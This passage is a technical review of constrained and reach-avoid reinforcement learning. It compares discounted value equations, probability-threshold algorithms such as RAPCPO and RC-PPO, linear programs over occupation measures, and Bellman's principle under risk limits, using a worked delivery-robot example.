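The agent takes the better of stopping in s and continuing with its best action, and h(s) overrides the result if s is bad. This equation has the same defect as the undiscounted one for σ. If an agent can only stand still outside the goal, any number between h and ℓ satisfies the equation, including negative numbers, which would wrongly indicate success.

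The paper's remedy is a discounted version:

V(s) = (1 − γ) · max{ ℓ(s), h(s) } + γ · max{ h(s), min{ ℓ(s), minₐ V(s′) } }

The first term is the score the run would get if it ended in s. Ending outside the goal counts as a failure. Since ending immediately is never better than stopping at the best time, this term can only raise the score. So every state that the discounted equation classifies as successful is in fact successful, and the set of these states grows towards the true set as γ approaches 1. For the agent that stands still, the only solution is ℓ(s), which correctly indicates failure.

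In *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability*, Li, Gong and Herbert (2026) discount without shrinking the set. They work in continuous time and multiply each margin by a positive factor that decays with time. A positive factor can't change the margin's sign, so the states with a negative score are exactly those from which the system can reach the goal safely, whatever the discount rate.

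Such guarantees apply to exact solutions. The neural networks that the 2021 paper trained on its equation sometimes predicted success from states where the learned policy failed. The rate of these false successes was 6.6% and 7.9% for two versions of a simulated car, 20% for a lunar lander, and 23.3% for a pursuit game between two cars. Simulating the learned policy from a given state reliably shows whether it succeeds, provided the simulator is accurate. Training converged extremely slowly when the discount γ started at 0.99, so in the harder experiments γ started at 0.8 and rose towards 1.

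Margins also don't measure cost. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) introduced a method that does, called RC-PPO. It extends the state with a violation flag, like the one Huh and Yang use, and a budget from which each step's cost is subtracted. A run succeeds only if it reaches the goal with no violation flagged and a budget of at least zero, so the smallest starting budget that permits success is the minimum cost of reaching the goal safely. If the robot's detour never failed, a budget of 5 would be enough, but a budget of 4 would not. RC-PPO trains one policy for all budgets and then searches for the smallest workable budget in each state.

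On a set of simulated tasks, RC-PPO reached the goal about as often as the best alternatives at up to 57% lower cost. It also beat the best trade-offs that So and colleagues found by running ordinary training with a grid of weights on goal, danger and cost. Its theory assumes deterministic dynamics, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Another limitation is that two policies that miss the goal can get the same value even if only one of them is unsafe.

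When these methods account for noise, they usually treat it as an opponent who always picks the worst disturbance. Fontanari and colleagues show how pessimistic this can be, using a one-dimensional system with a control input of at most 1 and a random push of at most 4. If the push is always at its worst, the system can't reach the goal from anywhere outside it. But a push of 4 is four standard deviations from the mean, and under the actual noise the system succeeds with high probability from a considerable range of states.

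### A lower bound on the probability

Averaging the margins over random outcomes does not give a probability. Suppose a run ends 1 metre inside the goal with probability 0.9 and 20 metres inside a forbidden area with probability 0.1. The average margin is +1.1, which indicates failure. If the run instead ends only 1 metre inside the forbidden area with probability 0.1, the average is −0.8, which indicates success. The probability of success is 0.9 in both cases.

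Pan and colleagues fix the margins at the ends of a run. They set ℓ to −M at the goal and to some positive number elsewhere, and h to M in bad states and −M elsewhere. Taking M = 1 for simplicity, their equation is

V(s) = max{ h(s), min{ ℓ(s), γ · E[ V(s′) ] } }

where E averages over the policy's actions and the random successors. Taking a maximum or minimum with a fixed number never increases the difference between two estimates, so the discount still guarantees a single bounded solution. V is −1 at the goal and 1 in a bad state. For a robot that stays put it is 0, whatever ℓ is.

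Their main theorem says that if V(s) is negative, then σ(s) is at least −V(s). Pan and colleagues prove it by checking that V meets a set of conditions in Xue's earlier work, but the idea is short enough to give directly:

1. Let u = −V, so that u is 1 at the goal and −1 in bad states.
2. In an ordinary state where u is positive, V is negative. The positive number ℓ(s) then can't be the minimum, and h(s) = −1 can't be the maximum, so u(s) is exactly γ times the average of u over the successors.
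3. Follow the run until it reaches the goal or a state where u is zero or negative. Applying step 2 repeatedly shows that u(s) is the average of u at the stopping point, discounted for the time taken.
4. Runs that stop at the goal contribute at most 1 each. Runs that stop elsewhere contribute nothing or less, and the contribution of runs that have not stopped shrinks to zero with the discount.

So u(s) is at most the probability of stopping at the goal, which is at most σ(s).

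A one-step example shows how loose the bound can be. From some state, the agent moves to the goal with probability 0.9 and to a bad state with probability 0.1. The average of V over the successors is −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, so V = −0.8γ and the theorem gives a lower bound of 0.8γ on the success probability, which is actually 0.9. Discounting accounts for part of the gap, but even as γ approaches 1 the bound only approaches 0.8, because the equation subtracts the probability of failure from the probability of success. The plain discounted equation, which counts a failure as 0, gives 0.9γ for the same example.

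When all the randomness is in the last step, as it is here, the certificate without its discount is 2σ − 1. A policy that succeeds half the time gets no certificate, and one that succeeds 75% of the time gets a certificate of 0.5.

The max-min equation never gives a better bound than the plain one, so its advantage must lie in learning. Pan and colleagues argue that a goal margin that varies from state to state gives the agent information before it reaches the goal. That can only be part of the explanation, since ℓ affects the exact solution only where failure outweighs success. The max-min equation probably also helps because it gives different values to a state where the agent idles and one where it is about to crash, while the plain equation gives both 0.

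### Correcting for the discount

For long tasks the discount is the larger problem. With γ = 0.95, the theorem certifies 0.72 for the robot's shortcut and 0.35 for the detour. Pan and colleagues therefore divide by a *compensation factor*, which is the average discount over successful runs:

φ(s) = E[ γᵀ | the run reaches the goal safely ]

The factor φ is about 0.90 for the shortcut and 0.36 for the detour. Dividing the estimates by φ gives 0.80 for the shortcut and 0.98 for the detour, which restores the right order. On the one-step branch, φ equals γ, so the normalised estimate is 0.8. Dividing by φ removes the effect of the discount but does not undo the subtraction of failures.

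Pan and colleagues state that the normalised estimate is not a certified bound. If V and φ were exact, the estimate could not exceed σ, because −V is at most the plain discounted probability σ_γ, which equals φ · σ. But in training, neural networks estimate both V and φ. Only successful episodes provide data on φ, and if the estimate of φ is half its true value, the apparent probability of success doubles.

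The training procedure also differs from the equation in the theorem. It applies the maximum and minimum to each sampled successor and then averages, so a sampled failure counts for at most ℓ(s) instead of 1. On the one-step branch with ℓ(s) = 0.2, the normalised estimate is about 0.88 instead of 0.8. This happens to be closer to the truth, but the estimate for a given probability of success depends on a distance function that the designer chose.

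### The algorithm

The aim of Pan and colleagues' algorithm, RAPCPO, is to minimise cost in states where the agent can achieve the required success p, and to maximise the probability of success everywhere else. It trains a policy and three further networks, which estimate V, the expected cost and φ. Each round goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy, and use the transitions to update the estimates of V and cost.
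2. Divide the visited states into those where the normalised estimate is at least p and those where it is lower.
3. In the second group, change the policy so as to improve V.
4. In the first group, compute one change that would improve V and another that would reduce the cost. If they conflict, remove from each the part that works against the other, then add them.
5. If an episode reached the goal safely at step T, update φ at each state it visited, using γ raised to the number of steps that remained. Otherwise leave φ alone.

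Suppose the estimates for the robot are exact. If p is 0.7, the shortcut's estimate of 0.80 passes, and the algorithm can favour the shorter route. If p is 0.85, the shortcut fails the test even though it actually meets the requirement.

Pan and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions on step sizes and exploration, the policy converges to a local optimum of this substitute objective. The proof doesn't show that the final policy succeeds with probability p, and the algorithm doesn't enforce the requirement in each round.

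### Results, and what p does

Pan and colleagues compared RAPCPO with RC-PPO on simulated control tasks, using p = 0.5 and γ = 0.999. After the same number of training iterations, RAPCPO reached the goal safely in 78.49% of runs on PointGoal, a navigation task, against 62.29% for RC-PPO. On FixedWing, an aircraft task, the figures were 88.67% and 73.98%. RAPCPO's average cost was also lower, by 43% on PointGoal and 35% on FixedWing. Both tasks are deterministic, so the results show that RAPCPO learns faster in the setting RC-PPO was designed for, but not that it handles probabilities well.

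Pan and colleagues tested RAPCPO in random environments by adding 10% Gaussian noise to the actions of two simulated running robots, Safety Hopper and Safety HalfCheetah. RAPCPO's average cost was 34% and 40% below RC-PPO's, and it reached the goal more often than every other method they tested. However, the constrained-MDP baselines had to meet a stricter requirement of zero expected failures, which noise may make impossible, while RAPCPO needed a success probability of only 0.5.

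A separate experiment compared the plain discounted equation with the max-min one. Both versions used the compensation factor and the same number of iterations.

| Task | Plain equation | Max-min equation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Hopper | 0.3218 | 0.9434 |
| Safety HalfCheetah | 0.4387 | 0.7986 |
| PointGoal | 0.4526 | 0.7821 |
| FixedWing | 0.4713 | 0.8764 |

Each entry is the share of runs that reached the goal safely. The equation with the looser bound produced much better policies on all four tasks, so ease of learning mattered more than a tight bound.

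Pan and colleagues also varied p on Safety Hopper. With p = 0, the robot hardly moved, so it incurred little cost and rarely reached the goal. For every value from 0.1 to 0.7, it reached the goal at a high rate with a moderate increase in cost. From 0.8 upwards, the cost rose sharply while the success rate barely improved.

If p were a calibrated threshold and success took energy, the lowest-energy policy allowed at p = 0.1 should succeed far less often than the one allowed at p = 0.7. On this task, p worked more like a switch between 0 and 0.1, and above 0.7 it worked more like a weight balancing success against energy use. One reason is that step 4 keeps improving V in states that already pass the test, and Pan and colleagues say that the success probability therefore typically ends up above p. Any Hopper policy that moves at all may also nearly always succeed, which would flatten the curve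 for any method. Either way, overshooting satisfies an "at least p" requirement, but a designer can't use p to get a lower-energy policy with a chosen level of reliability. The only direct check of the estimates against true probabilities used the plain equation on FrozenLake, a small grid world. The compensation factor made those estimates much more accurate, but the check doesn't cover the max-min equation that produced the main results.

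### Learning the probability without a discount

Fontanari and colleagues estimate σ for an already trained policy. They run the policy from many random starting states, store each pair of successive states, and train a network whose target is 0 in a bad state, 1 at the goal, and its own estimate for the next state everywhere else. There is no discount, so the output is directly a probability as long as every run would eventually end. Stopping a simulation early does not add a deadline to the requirement, because the target for the last stored state still comes from an estimate of what would have followed.

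They tested the network on a race between two drones and on Hopper, which had to cover a set distance without falling. For each of 1,000 test states, they ran 4,000 simulations to establish whether the policy succeeded with probability at least 0.99. They compared the network with a margin-based method that treats noise as an opponent. On Hopper, the network gave almost no false alarms, and its median rate of missed failures was about 4 percentage points lower than the other method's. But it needed about eight and a half hours of computation, compared with six minutes for the margin-based method.

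These tests use only one threshold, 0.99, so they don't establish whether runs given a 0.7 probability of success succeed 70% of the time. Another experiment suggests that predictions near 1 are somewhat too high. Fontanari and colleagues let a fast policy control Hopper and switched to a more cautious one whenever the predicted probability of success fell below 0.99. On average, 97.2% of runs succeeded, up from 90.8% without the switch but short of 99%. They attribute the shortfall to the fast policy visiting states unlike those in the training data.

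Hoshino and Nakahira (2026), in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, remove the discount by adding a deadline. They include the remaining time in the state and make both the goal and the bad states absorbing. The agent receives a reward of 1 if it is at the goal when time runs out and 0 otherwise, so the expected total reward is the probability of reaching the goal safely before the deadline. Because each estimate depends only on estimates with less time remaining, the equation has one solution, and standard algorithms can use γ = 1.

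For a system that moves continuously under random noise, this probability also obeys a differential equation. With one coordinate x, remaining time τ, drift f and noise of size ν, it is

∂σ/∂τ = f · ∂σ/∂x + ½ · ν² · ∂²σ/∂x²

A physics-informed neural network learns by reducing both the mismatch between the two sides of such an equation and the error at the boundaries, where the answer is known. This method is poorly suited to reach-avoid problems because any constant function satisfies the differential equation, and all the information about success and failure comes from the boundaries. Hoshino and Nakahira found that training on the mismatch alone could produce a nearly trivial solution with a small error.

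To fix this, they start with temporal-difference learning on simulated runs, which carries information inwards from the goal and the bad states, and then gradually shift the weight to the differential equation. In a one-dimensional test, this recovered the correct function where the purely physics-informed method failed. They also applied it to a drifting car with eight state variables, including time, which is more than grid-based methods can usually handle.

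The differential equation also gives a bound on the error, which temporal-difference learning lacks. If the final network nearly satisfies the equation and its boundary conditions, its estimate is close to the true success probability of the learned policy, even if that policy is not the best one. The bound requires noise that acts in every direction and a slightly blurred goal boundary, and it contains a constant that depends on the system. Checking how nearly the network satisfies the equation also requires a formula for the drift and the noise, whereas Fontanari and colleagues need only a simulator.

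## What a probability threshold requires of a policy

Once risk and safe success each have a value function, a designer can state exactly what a policy has to achieve. Let V be the expected total cost and s₀ the start state, and take the thresholds δ and p as given. The problem is then:

minimise V(s₀) subject to ρ(s₀) ≤ δ and σ(s₀) ≥ p

Since σ + ρ is at most 1, requiring a success probability σ of at least p already keeps the risk ρ at or below 1 − p. A separate risk limit δ matters only if it is smaller than 1 − p.

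For the delivery robot, suppose δ = 0.05 and p = 0.9. If only the success requirement applies, the lowest-cost policy is always to take the shortcut, which has a cost of 1 and a risk of 10%. If only the risk limit applies, the lowest-cost policy is to stay put. If both apply, it is a mixture of all three choices.

### Counting how often each action is used

Both probabilities depend on the policy in a complicated way, because changing the action in one state changes how often the agent visits every later state. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) adds that the usual Bellman equation for the best policy no longer holds once there are constraints, so one can't work backwards from the end of the task either. The standard solution is to change the unknowns. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s during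 a run, a quantity that *Resource-Driven Mission-Phasing Techniques for Constrained Agents in Stochastic Environments* (2014) calls the occupation measure. In terms of x, the problem is to minimise Σ c(s, a) · x(s, a), where c is the cost of a step, subject to:

- Σₐ x(s, a) = start(s) + Σ P(s | s′, a′) · x(s′, a′) for every ordinary state s
- Σ P(bad | s, a) · x(s, a) ≤ δ
- Σ P(goal | s, a) · x(s, a) ≥ p
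- x(s, a) ≥ 0

The first condition balances departures from each state against arrivals, where start(s) is 1 in the start state and 0 elsewhere. The second adds up the expected number of entries into a bad state, which equals ρ because a run enters at most once. *Safe Dynamic Programming* (Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2021) computes the risk the same way, multiplying expected visits by the chance of entering a bad state on the next step. The third condition adds up the expected number of entries into the goal.

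Every line is linear in x, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves reliably. The solution gives the policy π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σₐ′ x(s, a′). If the agent idles forever, some x becomes infinite, so the program has to treat idling forever as a move to a third absorbing state.

### The robot's cheapest mix

The robot chooses only once, so its unknowns are simply the probabilities of the three choices. Let x₁ be the probability of the shortcut, x₂ that of the detour and x₃ that of staying put. The program minimises x₁ + 5x₂ subject to:

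- x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1
- 0.1x₁ + 0.01x₂ ≤ 0.05
- 0.9x₁ + 0.99x₂ ≥ 0.9

If both limits hold with equality, the risk limit gives x₁ = 0.5 − 0.1x₂. Substituting this into the success limit gives 0.45 + 0.9x₂ = 0.9, so x₂ = 0.5, x₁ = 0.45 and x₃ = 0.05. The cost is 0.45 + 2.5 = 2.95.

| Policy | Cost | Success | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the shortcut | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Always the detour | 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
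| Best mix of the two routes (44% shortcut, 56% detour) | 3.22 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Best mix of all three choices (45%, 50%, 5%) | 2.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The policy that uses the least energy takes the full 5% risk and succeeds on only 90% of runs, because lowering the risk or raising the success rate would take more energy and the problem rewards neither. The probability of never finishing, 1 − σ − ρ, is then 1 − p − δ = 0.05, so the robot stays put on one run in twenty. A designer may have set p = 0.9 to allow for bad luck, but the robot can use that allowance to save energy by refusing deliveries.

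The policy is also random. Of the three fixed choices, only the detour meets both limits, so a robot that is not allowed to randomise has a cost of 5 instead of 2.95. Mixing three choices is typical with two limits. By a classical result, an optimal policy needs to mix at most one more deterministic policy than there are constraints. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) tightens this bound for long-run average costs by counting only constraints that bind at the optimum, and counting redundant ones once. In the mix of two routes, the success limit does not bind, so two choices are enough.

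People near the robot may not expect the limit to apply only to the average over such a lottery. The robot takes a route with twice the permitted risk on 45% of its trips, and its detours and refusals the rest of the time bring the average down.

### Prices at which every choice ties

One can also move the limits into the objective, with a Lagrange multiplier for each. Let λ be the price of risk and μ the price of missing success:

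V + λ · (ρ − δ) + μ · (p − σ)

Without the constant terms, the scores are 1 + 0.1λ − 0.9μ for the shortcut, 5 + 0.01λ − 0.99μ for the detour and 0 for staying put, where lower is better. The best mix uses all three choices, so their scores must be equal at the optimal λ and μ. Otherwise, moving probability to the choice with the lowest score would improve the total. Setting both routes' scores to 0 gives λ = 39 and μ = 49/9, or about 5.44.

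These numbers measure how each limit affects the minimum cost. Raising the permitted risk from 0.05 to 0.06 lowers the minimum cost by 0.39, from 2.95 to 2.56. Raising the required success probability from 0.9 to 0.91 increases it by about 0.054. The risk limit has the larger effect here because reducing risk means replacing shortcuts with detours.

The constant terms, −39 × 0.05 + 5.44 × 0.9, come to 2.95, the cost of the best mix. The multipliers 39 and 5.44 therefore give the right cost, but they do not determine the policy. An agent trained with a penalty of 39 for a fall and a bonus of 5.44 for a delivery gets an expected return of 0 from every choice and every mixture of choices. It could always take the shortcut, or never move, and still be optimal for that reward.

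Changing the multipliers slightly does not help. With λ = 38 the best policy always takes the shortcut, with λ = 40 it never moves, and with λ = 39 and μ = 5.5 it always takes the detour. No fixed multipliers make the 45/50/5 mix the only optimum, which is a problem for gradient methods that search for multipliers during training.

### Remembering the draw

If the robot redraws from the 45/50/5 mix at every step, it breaks the risk limit. Drawing "stay put" then only delays the robot, and it eventually sets off. It takes the shortcut with probability 0.45/0.95, or about 47%, and its risk rises to 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%.

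A stationary policy uses the same action probabilities whenever the agent is in a given state. Any stationary policy under which the robot ever sets off amounts to a mix of the two routes, so the lowest cost such a policy can achieve within the limits is 3.22. To achieve 2.95, the robot has to make a single random draw and remember the result.

*Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach—Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a stationary policy can lose. The paper maximises the success probability σ subject to a limit on the risk ρ, with no cost term. In its example, an agent can either wait or try. An attempt changes nothing with probability 0.9, and otherwise it ends in the bad state with probability β or at the goal with probability 1 − β. A stationary policy that ever tries, however rarely, keeps trying until it reaches one of these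 two states, so its risk is β. If the permitted risk is β(1 − β), slightly less than β, the only permitted stationary policy never tries, and its success probability is 0.

A policy can choose at random, once at the start, either to try until the end (with probability 1 − β) or to wait forever (with probability β). Its risk is then β(1 − β), exactly the permitted amount, and it succeeds with probability (1 − β)². With β = 0.05, the risk is 0.0475 and the success probability is 0.9025, while the stationary policy's success probability is 0. This difference approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

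The upper limit on risk causes the difficulty because it requires the agent to stop trying on some runs. Lower limits alone do not cause it. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) uses a linear program for several goals, each with a minimum probability, and shows that a solution gives a memoryless policy that meets them all.

To compute the best policy, Omidi and colleagues turn the probabilities into long-run averages. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every step spent at the goal. Since the goal is absorbing, a run that reaches it has a long-run average of 1, however long it takes to get there, and any other run has an average of 0. The expected undiscounted average is therefore σ. A second signal, equal to 1 at every step outside the bad states, has an expected average of 1 − ρ. Maximising σ while keeping ρ at most δ is then a constrained MDP with average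 rewards.

The linear program has two sets of unknowns. The unknown z(s, a) is the long-run fraction of time the agent spends taking action a in state s, and y(s, a) describes how the agent moves through the states before it settles into its long-run behavior. The program can handle an agent that idles forever, because the fraction of time it spends idling is finite.

Omidi and colleagues extract a policy from the solution using a method by Krass and Vrieze. The agent starts by following the action proportions in y. At each state s, it switches permanently to the proportions in z with probability z(s) / (z(s) + y(s)), where z(s) and y(s) are totals over actions. For the robot's mix, z is 0.05 and y is 0.95 at the start, so the robot switches to waiting forever with probability 5% and otherwise leaves by one of the routes. The policy needs only one bit of memory, to record whether the switch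 has happened.

Omidi and colleagues tested this on a ship that has to cross a windy river to a port without hitting an island or the banks. The ship can anchor permanently in an area of shallow water.

| Permitted risk | Reaches the port | Anchors forever | Hits the island or a bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.867 | 0.050 |
| 0.15 | 0.401 | 0.449 | 0.150 |
| 0.35 | 0.669 | 0 | 0.331 |

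At a permitted risk of 0.05, the best policy leaves the ship at anchor 87% of the time. The last row gives the highest probability of success the ship can reach when the risk limit has no effect, so no policy could meet a required success of 0.7 at any permitted risk.

The gain from switching was modest here. Across 12 risk limits, the switching policy reached the port up to 15.96% more often (0.160 versus 0.138) than a stationary policy built from the same solution, and at some limits the two were equal. A different stationary policy might do better than the one tested. The guarantee covers only a grid model whose transition probabilities were estimated from 100 random disturbances per state and action, and does not automatically extend to the continuous river.

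### A limit at the start or in every state

All the limits so far apply to the start state. A designer may instead want the risk to be at most δ from every state the robot can be in. Wisniewski and Bujorianu's *p-safety* requires that, from each ordinary state, the probability of entering a forbidden state before reaching the target is at most p. Their p is the permitted risk, written δ here, not a required probability of success.

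The robot's cost was 2.95 under the start-state limits, and it is higher when the limits apply in every state. A risk limit of 0.05 in every state rules out the shortcut, because once the robot is on it, the risk is 0.1 and the robot has no further choice. The robot must then take the detour on at least 0.9/0.99, or about 91%, of runs, which raises the average cost to about 4.55. If the success requirement also applies in every state, the robot is never allowed to give up, so it must take the detour every time, at a cost of 5.

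Limiting the risk in every state is a stronger requirement than limiting it only at the start, because the risk at the start is an average of the risks in later states. It can also be impossible to meet, because many accidents become unavoidable a moment before they happen, and the risk at that moment is 1 under any policy.

A limit imposed at the start state makes the best policy depend on where the run begins. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) sets out a discounted linear program in which the probabilities of the starting states appear in the flow conditions. Changing these probabilities can change the best action in a state that can be reached from different starting points, which does not happen in an ordinary MDP.

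### Why Bellman's principle can fail

Under Bellman's principle, a policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal from every state it reaches. *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* (Misra, Wisniewski and Kallesøe, 2023) uses a counterexample by Haviv (1996) to show that the principle can fail when there is a risk limit. In the counterexample, the limit is 0.125. From state i, the system moves with probability 0.5 to a branch with a risk of 0.2 and no decision to make. Otherwise it moves to state j, where the policy chooses between two actions. Action a costs 20 and has a risk of 0.05, while action b costs 10 and has a risk of 0.1.

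| Action in j | Risk from i | Risk from j |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125 | 0.05 |
| b | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 | 0.10 |

A run that starts in j should use b, which has the lower cost and is within the limit. A run that starts in i faces the same choice when it reaches j, but has to use a. An algorithm that works backwards from j to i would choose b in j and exceed the limit from i.

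Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, argue that the policy is still optimal in j, but for a different limit. The branch with a risk of 0.2 uses more than its share of the allowance, which leaves

(0.125 − 0.5 × 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.05

for j, and only a meets that limit. They prove a general version for long-run averages: if a policy satisfies their optimality conditions at the start, the same multipliers also satisfy a Bellman equation in every state it reaches. The prices of the constraints do not change along the way, but the remaining allowance does.

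The remaining allowance can be unreasonably large in states that the agent seldom visits. Suppose the permitted risk is 0.05, the agent reaches some state on 1% of runs, and its risk on the other 99% is 0.045. The allowance in that state is (0.05 − 0.99 × 0.045) / 0.01, or about 0.55. A policy could take a 55% risk there and still stay within the limit at the start. Chong and colleagues concede that one can object to a limit that depends on the past. They cite time consistency, the criterion that a decision should not depend on events that can no longer happen. In state j, the reason for rejecting b is the dangerous branch, which can no longer happen.

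Misra and colleagues make the same objection and impose the limit in every state. They give each state its own multiplier and solve a zero-sum game in which the agent picks actions to lower the total and an opponent picks multipliers to raise it. In Haviv's example, their calculation selects b, which breaks their limit because the risk from i is then 0.15. They mistakenly apply the multiplier for i only to the 0.1 of risk from the branch without a choice, and omit the risk incurred after j. If the limit holds in both states, only a is permitted, but b is still the better choice for a run that starts in j. Imposing the limit everywhere therefore does not restore Bellman's principle in this example.

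One way to restore it is to make the allowance part of the state. Let V(s, d) be the lowest cost from s with a risk of at most d. Then

V(s, d) = min [ c(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, d(s′)) ]

where the minimum is over actions a and over allowances d(s′) whose average, weighted by P(s′ | s, a), is at most d. A randomised policy also divides the allowance between its actions. In Haviv's example, i gives 0.2 to the dangerous branch and 0.05 to j. The equation is now an ordinary Bellman equation, but every state has a continuous extra coordinate, which makes it much more expensive to solve.

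Other methods store a simpler quantity, a remaining budget like the one in RC-PPO. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) uses such a budget to turn one constraint on the whole run into a constraint at each step. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a related method, Sauté RL, which tries to keep the total cost within budget on almost every run. A remaining budget suits costs that build up gradually, such as energy use. It does not solve Haviv's example, because nothing bad has happened by the time the system reaches j. The remaining budget is still 0.125, so b still looks acceptable.

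### One deterministic policy for every state

*Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* requires a policy to meet the probability limit in every state, to be deterministic so that people can explain its decisions, and to be the best policy from every state at once. Where no safe action exists, the policy should pick the least unsafe one. Misra and colleagues note that finding the best deterministic policy for a constrained MDP is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves all large cases in reasonable time. The combined requirements can also prevent learning from converging.

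The example is a corridor with a failure state at the left end, the goal at the right end and two positions between them. The agent chooses "left" or "right" only in the left-hand position, and moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.7. From the right-hand position, it reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns to the left-hand position. Each step gives a reward of −1, so "left" gives the better return by ending episodes sooner, usually in failure. The permitted risk of failure is 0.85.

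1. Suppose the current policy is "right". The estimated risk of going left is 0.82, because the estimate assumes that the agent goes left once and then always goes right. This is within the limit, so the agent switches to "left".
2. Under the new policy, the agent goes left every time it returns, and the true risk is 0.89. This exceeds the limit. The estimated risk of "right" is 0.73, so the agent switches back.
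3. The estimated risk of "left" is 0.82 again, and the cycle repeats forever.

A random policy would solve the problem by going left 82% of the time, which gives a risk of 0.85, exactly at the limit. If only deterministic policies are allowed, the paper's remedy is to keep a record of past violations. An action stays permitted only if it has passed the test in every round so far, so "left" is permanently excluded after step 2, and the policy settles on "right" with a risk of 0.59.

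This rule works if each round measures risk accurately, but early estimates in reinforcement learning are often close to random, and a single bad one could permanently exclude a good action. The full algorithm therefore uses growing time horizons instead of rounds of learning. The probability of failing within one step depends only on the current action, so the agent can estimate it without knowing its future policy. The algorithm uses that estimate to choose the permitted actions, computes the risk of failing within two steps under the resulting policy, and continues up to N steps. An action is permitted only if its estimated risk is within the limit at every horizon. The set of permitted actions can only shrink, so it eventually stops changing.

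The risk estimates tend to be too high because each horizon reuses the risk of an earlier, less restricted policy. The resulting policy is cautious and may not be the best one. In a test on a grid with a cliff, the ordinary method often reported unsafe policies as safe over a wide range of limits around 0.8. The recursive version with a horizon of 15 steps showed no oscillation and no violations. This version needs a model of the transition probabilities, and the test covers only one small environment.

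### Limits that each state can check alone

Bellman's principle does hold if one can decide which actions are permitted in each state without knowing the rest of the policy. The simplest case is a constraint that must hold at every step without exception. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) calls a state viable if the agent can keep satisfying the constraint from there, and an action safe if it satisfies the constraint at the current step and leads only to viable states. Removing the unsafe actions leaves an ordinary MDP, in which one deterministic policy is optimal from every viable state. The conflict in Haviv's example cannot arise because there is no permitted probability of violation to divide between branches.

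Wisniewski and Bujorianu propose a local test, called *relative safety*, for risk limits above zero. In each state, the probability of entering a bad state on the next step must be at most q times the probability of reaching the goal on the next step. Multiplying both sides by the expected number of visits to that state and summing over all states gives ρ ≤ q · σ, where ρ is the probability of ever entering a bad state and σ is the probability of reaching the goal. If every run eventually ends, σ = 1 − ρ, so the risk ρ is at most q / (1 + q). Choosing q = δ / (1 − δ) therefore keeps the risk at or below δ. For δ = 0.05, q is 1/19.

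The test is sufficient but not necessary, although the wording of the lemma suggests the reverse. On the last step, the shortcut fails because its risk of 0.1 exceeds its allowance of 0.9/19, or 0.047, while the detour passes because its risk of 0.01 is below its allowance of 0.052. But if the detour's 1% chance of a fall came at a staircase halfway along, the allowance there would be 0, because the robot can't reach the goal on the next step. The detour would then fail the test even though its overall risk would still be 1%.

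## Training a policy against the threshold

The linear program that finds the robot's lowest-cost mix needs every transition probability and has one unknown for each state and action. Nobody has all of these probabilities for a walking machine or a drone. The policy is usually a neural network instead, and training adjusts its parameters θ in many small steps based on sampled runs. To respect a threshold, training has to account at each step for how changing θ affects the risk. Most training methods avoid estimating this effect and instead limit the expected cumulative cost.

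### Unsafe steps and unsafe episodes

The usual method counts the steps the agent spends in a bad state and limits the expected total per episode. In episodes of 100 steps, a limit of 5 means that the agent is safe for at least 95% of the steps on average. A policy that is unsafe for 5 steps of every episode meets this limit but completes no episodes safely. A policy that is unsafe throughout 5% of its episodes and safe throughout the rest has the same expected total, but it completes 95% of its episodes safely.

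Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, compare limits on average safety with limits on the probability itself. They start from an earlier result of Paternain's. Suppose an episode has T + 1 states, at steps 0 to T. If the average share of safe states is at least 1 − δ/(T+1), then the agent stays safe for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. To see why, let N be the number of unsafe states in an episode:

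1. The average share of safe states is 1 − E[N]/(T+1), so the condition amounts to E[N] ≤ δ.
2. N is at least 1 in every episode with a violation and 0 in every other episode, so the probability of a violation is at most E[N].

For episodes of 100 states and δ = 0.05, an average safety of at least 99.95%, rather than 95%, guarantees that the risk is at most δ. This condition is not necessary. A policy that is unsafe throughout 5% of its episodes has an acceptable risk of exactly 0.05, but its expected number of unsafe states is 5, a hundred times the limit of 0.05.

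### The reward lost by counting steps

The delivery robot example shows how much the stricter condition can reduce the expected return. With a delivery bonus of 20, the expected return is 17 for the shortcut and 14.8 for the detour. Episodes last 30 steps, and a robot that falls stays in the bad state until the end. A fall at step 2 on the shortcut produces 29 unsafe states, and a fall at step 20 on the detour produces 11. The expected number of unsafe states is 0.1 × 29 = 2.9 for the shortcut and 0.01 × 11 = 0.11 for the detour.

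With δ = 0.05, even the detour breaks the condition, although its risk is only 0.01. The robot's best policy under the condition is to take the detour on 45% of runs and stay put on the rest, for an expected return of 6.7. A limit on the probability itself allows a mix of 44% shortcut and 56% detour, with an expected return of 15.8.

Chen and colleagues give a general bound on this loss. Let R* be the best expected reward under the probability limit and R̂ the best under the stricter condition on average safety. Then

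R̂ ≤ R* ≤ R̂ + λ̂ · δ · T/(T+1)

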